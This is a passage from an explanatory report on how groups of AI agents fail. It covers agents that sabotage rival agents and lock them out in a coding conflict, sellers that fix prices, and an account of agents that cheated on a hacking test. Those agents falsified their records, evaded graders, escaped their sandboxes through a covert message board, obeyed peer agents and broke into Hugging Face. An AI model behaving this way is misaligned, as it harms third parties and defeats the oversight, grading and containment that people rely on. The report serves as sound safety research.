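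Voting also improves safety less when agents' choices are correlated, as Reid and colleagues' fraud-detection example illustrated. Suppose five agents vote on whether a program is safe to release, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.9% of cases. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single agent.

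Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Even identical agents don't always duplicate one another's work. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with the same prompt searched 15 software projects for security flaws and coordinated through a shared forum. They built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. The agents in the job-queue experiment had no such forum.

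### Groups that overlook the decisive fact

A forum helps only if agents share what they know and the others take it seriously. Psychologists test this in people using a "hidden profile" task, where the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the first has more experience, but only one knows that this candidate lacks a licence the job requires. The group will choose correctly only if that agent recognises that its fact is decisive and mentions it, and the others give it more weight than their existing agreement.

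Anthropic ran 400 such discussions for each of several Claude models, with groups of four agents choosing between two options. A majority chose the right option in about 85% of discussions among Mythos 5 agents, but in only 17% to 36% of those among agents running on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. The weaker groups therefore had the information and could have used it, but they did worse than a coin toss because the agents favoured what everyone already knew. Human groups often fail in the same way.

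A companion experiment tested the opposite mistake, trusting a source too much. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy on the routing task fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

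A general instruction to be more sceptical might help with the lying scout but would make the hidden-profile problem worse, because the one agent with the decisive fact can look just like an unreliable source. Anthropic argues that people handle this more through institutions than through individual judgement. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness. Better models may also help, since Mythos 5 did well on both tests. However, a group of four Mythos 5 agents still chose wrongly or reached no majority in about 15% of discussions, on questions that a single fully informed agent almost always answered correctly.

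### How often simulated teams went wrong

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for group failures in simulated workplaces and markets. Their paper, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, was first released as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. The table shows how often these failures occurred in seven of their experiments.

| Situation | Failure | Runs with the failure |
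|---|---|---|
| Ten agents check a false news story, and a summary agent gives the verdict | Accepts the story | 6 of 10 |
| Agents review a medical plan from a flawed adviser, without and with a note that the adviser is highly experienced | Choose the adviser's wrong plan | 0 of 10 without the note, 10 of 10 with it |
| A pipeline receives an ambiguous travel or trading request | Goes ahead without asking what the user meant | 12 of 12 |
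| Three agents share out a project in which two of the three steps pay badly | Leave a required step unassigned | 3 of 3 |
| One agent relays map data to another while also trying to raise its own score | Misreports some values | 8 of 8 |
| Three sellers set prices, under three versions of the prompt | Raise prices or keep them high | 1 of 5, 0 of 5 and 3 of 5 |
| Two agents try to pass a secret number through a monitor, with no code agreed beforehand | Succeed | 0 of 10 |

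The ambiguous requests are the clearest case of a failure that a test of one agent would miss. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it worked alone, but never in a pipeline. When a user asked for a trip to Springfield without naming the state, the planning agent picked one of the towns with that name. In the shared project, agents knew that the whole job would fail if any step went unclaimed, but they put off the unattractive steps, hoping another agent would take them.

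Another experiment shows that conformity can correct an error as well as cause one. A moderator had to choose a remedy for an overheating phone after hearing from engineers, who favoured a software patch (the right answer), and analysts, who favoured slowing the processor. When there were seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator that initially favoured the patch switched to slowing the processor in all four runs. When the numbers were reversed, a moderator that began with the wrong remedy switched to the patch in three of four runs.

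Huang and colleagues conclude that such failures arise "frequently" and are not "rare or pathological cases". Their results show that these set-ups can fail repeatedly, but not how often teams in real use fail. Ten runs are very few, and 6 failures in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Several experiments also nearly built the failure into their design. For example, seven of the ten news agents judged stories largely by their popularity, and the false story was popular. The models the paper names are also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

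### From opinions to harmful actions

Naming games and opinion lists measure what agents choose to say. A harmful action takes more steps, such as using a tool, and the model's training may lead it to refuse. Neither Flint and colleagues nor De Marzo and colleagues tested whether agents that drifted in a game would go on to act harmfully. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a proposal for how to study groups of agents, describes validation as the central methodological problem for such simulations. Validation means checking that a simulated group behaves like the real one it represents.

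De Marzo and colleagues' formula gives a reason to doubt that conformity alone would lead a group of well-trained agents to do something harmful, such as attacking another company's computers. A firm refusal to do harm corresponds to a large bias h in the formula. A group with a large enough bias returns to its preferred option even if most of its agents start with the other one, as the groups discussing renewable energy did. Drift should be most likely where a model is nearly indifferent between the options.

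But many decisions that affect safety are close calls, such as whether a warning is serious enough to pass on or a change needs another test. A model may have only a slight preference in such cases, and a group could drift towards carelessness without any agent doing something it would recognise as wrong. The consultancy teams that ignored their colleagues' ethical concerns fit this description, although the experiment did not measure conformity separately.

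Some evidence also comes from agents' actions. The agents that flooded the job queue were using real tools, and they left the system barely working. Some of Vaid's agents also started cheating after seeing only failed attempts at honest work, with no cheating to copy. In both cases the environment rewarded the bad behaviour, and such rewards may cause harmful drift more often than conformity alone does. More realistic games would not fully settle the question. When Flint and colleagues let agents give short reasons for their choices, larger groups still became more biased, but they did not establish whether groups in that version would also reverse their members' preferences.

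### What mixing different models changes

One possible remedy is to build a group from different models, so that they don't all share the same biases. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) proposes a system that selects several models for each question from a pool of more than 50. The naming game gives this idea some support. QwQ and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", so a mixed group would contain opposing tendencies. But Flint and colleagues did not test mixed groups, so it is unclear whether those tendencies would cancel out or the stronger one would prevail.

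Different models also tend to share biases and errors. De Marzo and colleagues compared the biases of their nine models across the opinion pairs and found that most tended to lean the same way, especially those from the same family. They attribute this to overlapping training data and similar training goals. *RAL2M* (2026), a paper on preventing false answers in customer service systems, reports that simple voting among different models often improves only slightly on the best single model, and can make results worse when several weaker models share an error and outvote a stronger one that is right.

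Voting helps less when agents make some of the same errors. Suppose each of the five voting agents is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a cause that affects all five at once, such as a mistake common in their training data. The majority is then wrong in about 5.1% of cases, compared with 10% for identical agents and 0.9% for independent ones. To find out where a real group falls between these limits, an operator would have to test the models on the same cases and count how often they fail together. Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

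Agents can be made to vary somewhat without changing the model, by giving them different sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found less bias and better performance when the agents in a group had different temperatures than when they all had the same one. It tested this on investment recommendations and on judging other models' answers, which are closer to real work than a naming game. Different temperatures make agents less likely to switch opinion all at once, but they can't supply knowledge that the underlying model lacks.

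## What happens when agents serve different goals or different people?

Two agents can undo each other's work because the people who instructed them want different things, even if neither person asked for anything wrong. In an online shop, the marketing department might tell its agent to keep a discount banner on the front page, while the legal department tells its agent to take down any offer with unclear terms. If neither agent knows about the other, the marketing agent puts the banner back after the legal agent removes it, and the legal agent removes it again.

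Each agent sees roughly what it would see if the website were faulty. Agents usually fix a fault and carry on, and a capable agent may also try to stop the fault from recurring, for instance by locking the page. The lock then obstructs the other agent. This is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because a banner with clear terms would have suited both departments better.

### Three coding agents and one program

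Anthropic created a more severe clash in August 2026. It told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language. The copies ran on separate virtual machines, and the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

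Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the rest with increasingly aggressive methods. Some locked rivals out of their accounts, repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, or disguised their own code as a rival's. One Opus 4.8 agent later admitted to the others that it had behaved badly.

Anthropic sorted the runs by whether the conflict ended by force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up) or truce (every agent agreed to a resolution). Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved for each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

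The experimenters made conflict almost certain by assigning incompatible tasks and giving every agent full control of the machine. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026), a commentary, calls the set-up closer to a stress test because these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but the commentary notes that Anthropic cites no specific case. The results therefore show how agents behave once such a conflict starts, but don't measure how often one would start.

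### Why greater skill did not simply bring better conduct

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then undid its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic found that these models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. A more skilled agent may be better at working out why its changes keep disappearing, but it can also seize control faster.

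Anthropic suspects that much of the difference in behaviour came from the agents' ability to consider one another's goals. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often failed to do this, and they behaved worst. An agent that recognises that the others are following their own instructions can negotiate with them, but technical skill alone does not produce this recognition.

An agent may take an action even when it recognises that the action is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that it represents these actions as transgressions as it carries them out.

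In many of the truces, agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead settled the conflict themselves with a contest over which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning not to be seen "metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up their users' instructions.

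*AI AgentTrust & Governance* points out that when the agents reached an agreement, two of the three users lost what they had asked for. The truce rate therefore counts as successes both runs in which agents handed the decision back to people and runs in which agents made it for them.

Newer models can also avoid conflicts by working separately. In a different Anthropic experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of code changes that often conflicted, and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents got most of their changes accepted while working on shared files.

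### Sellers that stop competing

Agents with opposing interests can also reach agreement too easily. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers offer the same product and buyers look for the lowest price. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

An example with two sellers, A and B, shows how competition should work. Each of 100 buyers buys one item from the cheaper seller, or the buyers split equally between the sellers if the prices match. Each cell gives A's profit, then B's.

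| | B charges 14 | B charges 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 14** | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| **A charges 13** | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

Seller A earns more by charging 13 than 14, whichever of those prices B charges. If B charges 14, A gets 300 instead of 200, and if B charges 13, A gets 150 instead of nothing. The same is true for B, so both charge 13 and earn 150. Either could then gain by charging a penny less, and the price keeps falling until it is close to 10. Matching at 14 is not a competitive outcome, because each seller is passing up a price cut that would earn it more in that round.

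Anthropic's agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

Sellers can keep prices high without talking if they meet repeatedly. If both sellers in the example charge 14 for ten rounds, each earns 2,000. If A cuts its price to 13 in the first round, it earns 300 in that round, but B can see the cut and match it. With both at 13 for the other nine rounds, A earns only 1,650 in total. A public price list makes cuts easy to spot, so it can discourage competition even though it seems to encourage it.

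Identical prices do not prove collusion, however, since fierce competition would also drive the agents to the same price, close to 10. Anthropic calls the silent version collusion but does not report what price the agents matched at. Copies of one model may also choose the same price independently, as the agents that picked the same branch name did. The private channel provides much stronger evidence because the agents wrote down their agreement.

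Agents did not always collude in other games. In most of Huang and colleagues' pricing runs, the sellers neither raised prices nor kept them high. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents could communicate, but they all betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their total rewards.

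### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

In much everyday work, people's requests compete only in part, and a compromise would serve most of them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well separate agents find such compromises. They compared teams in which every user had an agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four environments:

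- **Computing budget.** Agents for 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million.
- **Merge queue.** Four agents each have to fix a code change and add it to a common program before a release, but there isn't time to test all four changes.
- **Clinic.** Agents for 17 to 52 callers contact a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find that patient another time.
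- **Group orders.** Agents for 4, 8 or 16 people edit one meal order or trip booking. One person has made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, with the change that helped its teams most, or about as much as any other. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

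| Environment | Coordinator | Team | Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | A lead, a priority order and an early decision to drop one change | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on all information | 95% |
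| Group orders | About twice the team's success rate | | No purchase until the agent has read its messages | 73% of failed runs succeeded when repeated, compared with 46% without the change |

In the computing environment, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A developer who rewarded agents only for the group's score could therefore teach them to override other people's agents.

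More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases when the agents could not message one another and in 70% when they could, although both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. Teams often failed even when the agent handling the case had every relevant fact. This was true in 57% of the cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls and Opus 5 missed the deadline. Opus 5 agents usually offered these patients a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

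With group orders, the main problem seems to have been timing. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But agents handle messages in turn, and only 47% to 67% of the ordering agents had the request in view when they ordered. Agents that had it in view honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for the others. In most runs, at least one agent edited the order against the request, and in more than half of the Claude runs an agent made an unsupported claim about a person. Paliskara and colleagues do not say that these edits or claims caused the worse results, and they did not check the model that identified the claims against human judgement.

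### Fixes that did not carry over

A lead agent helped computing teams of every size, but giving a lead sole control of the final purchase did almost nothing for group orders. When repeated with that change, 47% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when repeated without it. A likely reason is that the computing teams needed someone to decide whose jobs mattered most, whereas a lead placing an order can still buy too early. Software that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages dealt with that problem directly.

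Written instructions also worked better in some tasks than in others. With them, the clinic teams did better than their coordinators, but the group-order teams still did much worse than theirs when given rules against overriding others and buying early. In the merge queue, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead as with one, once the agents knew the release manager's priorities. An operator therefore has to find out why a team fails before choosing a remedy.

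The clinic result does not show that separate agents are better than a coordinator, because the teams had the improved instructions and the coordinators did not. Most of the failures are also poor service rather than misalignment. The comparison still matters for safety because the coordinator also did better in the nine group-order scenarios with a safety request, and because a coordinator or lead is often unavailable. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a shared workspace may not have one. Two rival companies, for example, are unlikely to let one agent read both sets of instructions.

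### Training agents to cooperate or to resist

Developers could train agents to cooperate so that they fight less, but an agent that gives in easily may abandon its own user, as the Go and TypeScript agents did, and one that seeks agreement with rivals may fix prices. Training an agent to resist other agents' demands risks more fighting.

Anthropic encountered that risk with Claude Opus 4.7. It had trained the model in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, then found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8. The testing company Andon Labs then ran the new model on Vending-Bench 2, in which one agent manages a simulated vending business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct, but Opus 4.8 fell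 for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. It finished with $2,992 on the maximum effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7, and with $5,787 on the high setting, compared with $7,971.

This is direct evidence of a trade-off from the developer itself, but it does not isolate the cause, because Anthropic removed the business training and the resistance training together and the two models may differ in other ways. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a commentary on the release, asks which other areas of knowledge might similarly reduce honesty. Better results do not always require deceit. In a competitive version of the simulation, GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 without inventing quotes from suppliers, although it did take part in price cartels.

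In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing vending machines at the same location. When Andon Labs tested Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, according to a reference page titled *Andon Labs*. Claude models have colluded in the Arena since at least Opus 4.6, which formed a price-fixing cartel, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as less prone to price cartels than earlier Claude models, but also less successful in the Arena.

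Fable 5, the next model, was the only one to propose fixing prices when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted with the other agents much more overall.

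Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the model that almost always reached a truce over the coding task also formed cartels most often in Andon Labs' comparison. Both behaviours require agents to work out what the others want and find terms that all of them will accept, but they affect people outside the agreement differently. A truce can save users from an endless fight over their program, while a cartel makes buyers pay more. Training that rewarded agents simply for agreeing would encourage both.

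One model showing both truces and collusion does not prove that training for truces causes collusion. Anthropic calls the contests between Mythos 5 agents "emergent", which leaves open how far the model's training encouraged cooperation in general. A developer could test for a causal link by training two copies of a model that differ only in how strongly they learn to cooperate, then comparing them on the coding conflict and the pricing game.

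Paliskara and colleagues propose research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. That might have helped the person with the medication schedule. But in a market, the other agents and their users are the rival sellers, so an agent that considered only their welfare would have a reason to keep prices high. The training would also have to teach agents to consider people whom no agent in the conversation represents.

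## What do the incidents of 2026 show?

In July 2026, roughly 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched them for a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 agents in the test found a way to write to one another. The attack grew out of their joint effort to cheat on the test. Vaid planted the first cheat, but nobody did so here, and the agents attacked a real company.

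Two reports published on 26 August give the fullest account. OpenAI's technical report reconstructed the events and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents wrote to one another and how they reasoned. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety.

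### Two months of earlier signs

OpenAI runs its research agents in sandboxes, closed computer environments meant to control what the agents can reach. Many of these agents could still fetch software from one shared internal server. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the server and failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

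In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the server unavailable. OpenAI then discovered how far the agents had got, blocked the route they had used, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the board.

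OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the board existed or why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### The board returns

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves it broke in. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. However, the test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs the named flaw can't be used to get the flag, so an agent that follows the rules can't succeed on those tasks.

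OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. By the afternoon of 8 July, a few were exchanging messages through the new server. That night, another agent decided its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas, apparently unaware of the earlier exchange. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became the main board. By 13 July, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files. About half shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests.

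The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had found its flag in an unintended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent the following days trying to evade one by replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying their records or interfering with the grading.

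Some agents became orchestrators, handing out work to others, although OpenAI had designed no hierarchy for them. On 9 July, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, received the founder's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

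On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them. Early the next morning, it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including every leading coordinator of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

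Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, while it was investigating an attack on its own research systems. In that attack, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the shared server, and used them to regain administrator control. Like the cheats in Vaid's shared record, this material remained available to others after the agents that produced it had moved on.

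### What the agents were looking for

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. It had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reason or reasons each one gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
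| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The first two reasons are almost equally common, so the counts alone don't establish which mattered more. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely and considers the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might read another's record to find out how it was graded.

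Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One agent was the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers and then became one of the attack's main coordinators. It reasoned that logs from earlier runs might contain something new and that it had budget to spare for helping others.

### Did the group make its members worse?

The agents may have drawn one another into behaviour they would have avoided alone, or agents that were already cheating may have found one another. Both explanations have some support, and they apply to different stages of the incident.

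The agents began cheating before they were in contact with each other. The agent that tried to break out on 8 May had no message to copy. In July, the agents that discovered the board usually had impossible tasks, and found it while looking for a way to cheat. The shared server also held nearly 19 million entries that were not messages. METR estimates from a sample that more than 90% of these came from agents cheating on hacking tasks, and that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. Some of the agents on the board probably produced many of these entries, but the total suggests that cheating was common well beyond the conversation.

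The evidence for group influence is how participation in the attack grew. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% took part in early activity against Hugging Face. Once an agent confirmed a way to read the company's files, participation rose to more than 90% within hours. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

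Some agents also gave up their own chances of passing to help the group. To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed agents to run experiments that could ruin their own runs. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and press them to volunteer. When one agent that had agreed to shut down its own target program tried to delay, another told it that its score was already lost while the result would "save hundreds". The first agent appears to have gone ahead. An agent trying only to pass its own test would have had little reason to run such an experiment, although many volunteers believed they had already failed.

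The sudden rise in participation is hard to interpret because the message that set it off gave the other agents both an example and a working method. An agent working alone might also have attacked Hugging Face if it had found the same method. Vaid addressed this problem by varying permission and method separately, but nobody has rerun the July test with the same agents and no board. The table of motives is only modest evidence of social pressure, since 25 agents mentioned an assignment or division of labour and 21 mentioned helping others. But agents' stated reasons may leave out some of what influenced them, so the group's effect could be larger than these figures indicate.

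Agents could also use the board to restrain one another. One agent found that it could access an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked for consent on the board, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into granting access), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed the idea had found the Hugging Face credentials. In another case, an agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out. Such restraint was rare, and agents that raised ethical doubts usually carried on.

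Deferring to the board may have done the most harm because agents did it instead of deferring to people. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task or saw no easy way to do it, while others raised the matter on the board instead. Asking colleagues for approval would be good conduct in a well-run team, but these colleagues were taking part in the attack.

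The evidence best supports a combination of the two explanations. Agents came to the board already willing to cheat on a test. The board then gave them methods, assignments and a common cause, which turned the cheating into an attack on another company. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is evidence that working as a group greatly increased what the agents could do, but it is less certain how much it changed what they were willing to do.

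### Training as a suspected cause

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI says it trained the research model for persistence and collaboration among agents, among other abilities. Both qualities are useful in ordinary work, where agents retry after failures and share large jobs. But when agents have an impossible task and a board full of requests, the same qualities could produce the behaviour seen in July.

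An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that this training might explain why agents followed instructions from the board. The training rewards a sub-agent for doing what its orchestrator assigns, and an assignment from a stranger on the board may have looked much the same. The agents' language fits this explanation. For example, one agent reasoned, "We should obey collective," when it was asked to risk its run.

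The model may also have learned to look for message boards. OpenAI notes that it trained the model during the weeks when the first, unintended board was running. Erasing that board on 6 July could not remove anything the model had learned from using its messages. Such learning would help explain why agents rebuilt a board within about a day of the restart. However, they could also have invented it afresh, since at least two July boards seem to have started separately and agents came up with personal mailboxes more than once.

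The main set of transcripts from the board includes 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the roughly 700 attackers ran on the research model, about six in ten of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about three in ten of Sol's. This difference is consistent with the training explanation, but the figures are rounded, the two groups may have been active at different times, and the models may differ in many other ways. A proper test would compare models that differ only in their practice as sub-agents.

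METR could not run such a test. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI had restricted access to the research model, so METR could not question it or repeat the tasks with it. Training as a sub-agent is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

### The conditions of the test

OpenAI ran ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran without classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), the standing instructions used in OpenAI's products, or automatic review of their actions. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many steps of the attack, but it did not test this.

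The missing safeguards do more to explain why nothing stopped the agents than why the agents tried. Neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to comply with every request. But agents asked to break into software may have found it harder to tell where permitted hacking ended, and without the usual blocks they had fewer reminders of that limit.

The impossible tasks are a more direct cause. They gave thousands of agents the same reason to cheat at the same time. Because the tasks involved software flaws, many agents searched the shared package server for other versions of their target programs, and found one another there. Their belief in a strict grader then prolonged the search. Without it, they could have submitted their flags on the first night, which would still have been cheating but would have left them much less reason to attack anyone. An agent could have formed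 this belief by reading the paper, but agents also passed it on through the board. The founder told its successor about the strict grader in its handover, much as a planted false claim spread through the teams that Xie and colleagues studied.

### How the investigators worked

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens (about 750,000 words), and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of that length. The messages were also full of abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding record.

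The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the board had approved the change.

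GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule this out and was not confident that it would have noticed.

The evidence was not fully secure, because agents had learned to falsify parts of their own records. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to detect. METR considers it unlikely that agents altered the board's contents in any important way, but it could not rule it out.

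Missing data was a smaller problem by the end of the investigation. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, covering around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set. To test its coverage, METR drew 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. It estimates that it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The extra material changed the findings. METR discovered the falsified records only on the third visit, because an earlier search for deception had missed them.

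OpenAI also shaped the investigation. It set the dates and agreed the questions. These excluded the agents' earlier conduct in training, their later attack on OpenAI's systems and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the text notes any removal that hid something important to its conclusions. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, but it acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

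### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked the test throughout its systems. It disabled the parts of the server that agents had used for messages, and later removed the server from the research environment. It initially cut off outgoing network access from the sandboxes, and it required stronger isolation. By 25 July, it had halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and had moved the stored copies to restricted storage.

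The longer-term plan in OpenAI's technical report covers containment, wider monitoring of agents' chains of thought, changes to how the company trains models and tests their alignment, and a more central process for handling incidents. The last change responds to what happened on 27 June, when the people who saw the message board were not the ones who could have recognised its importance.

The first repair, in early July, shows the limits of closing one route at a time. OpenAI blocked the flaw that agents had used and restricted the requests they could make to the server. Within two days, other agents had found a different way to leave messages on it. Agents also had channels besides the main board, and some passed files through outside services and Hugging Face itself. The later measures went further by removing the server and the model together, so a quiet period afterwards would not show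 which had been the main cause.

### A second organisation's tests

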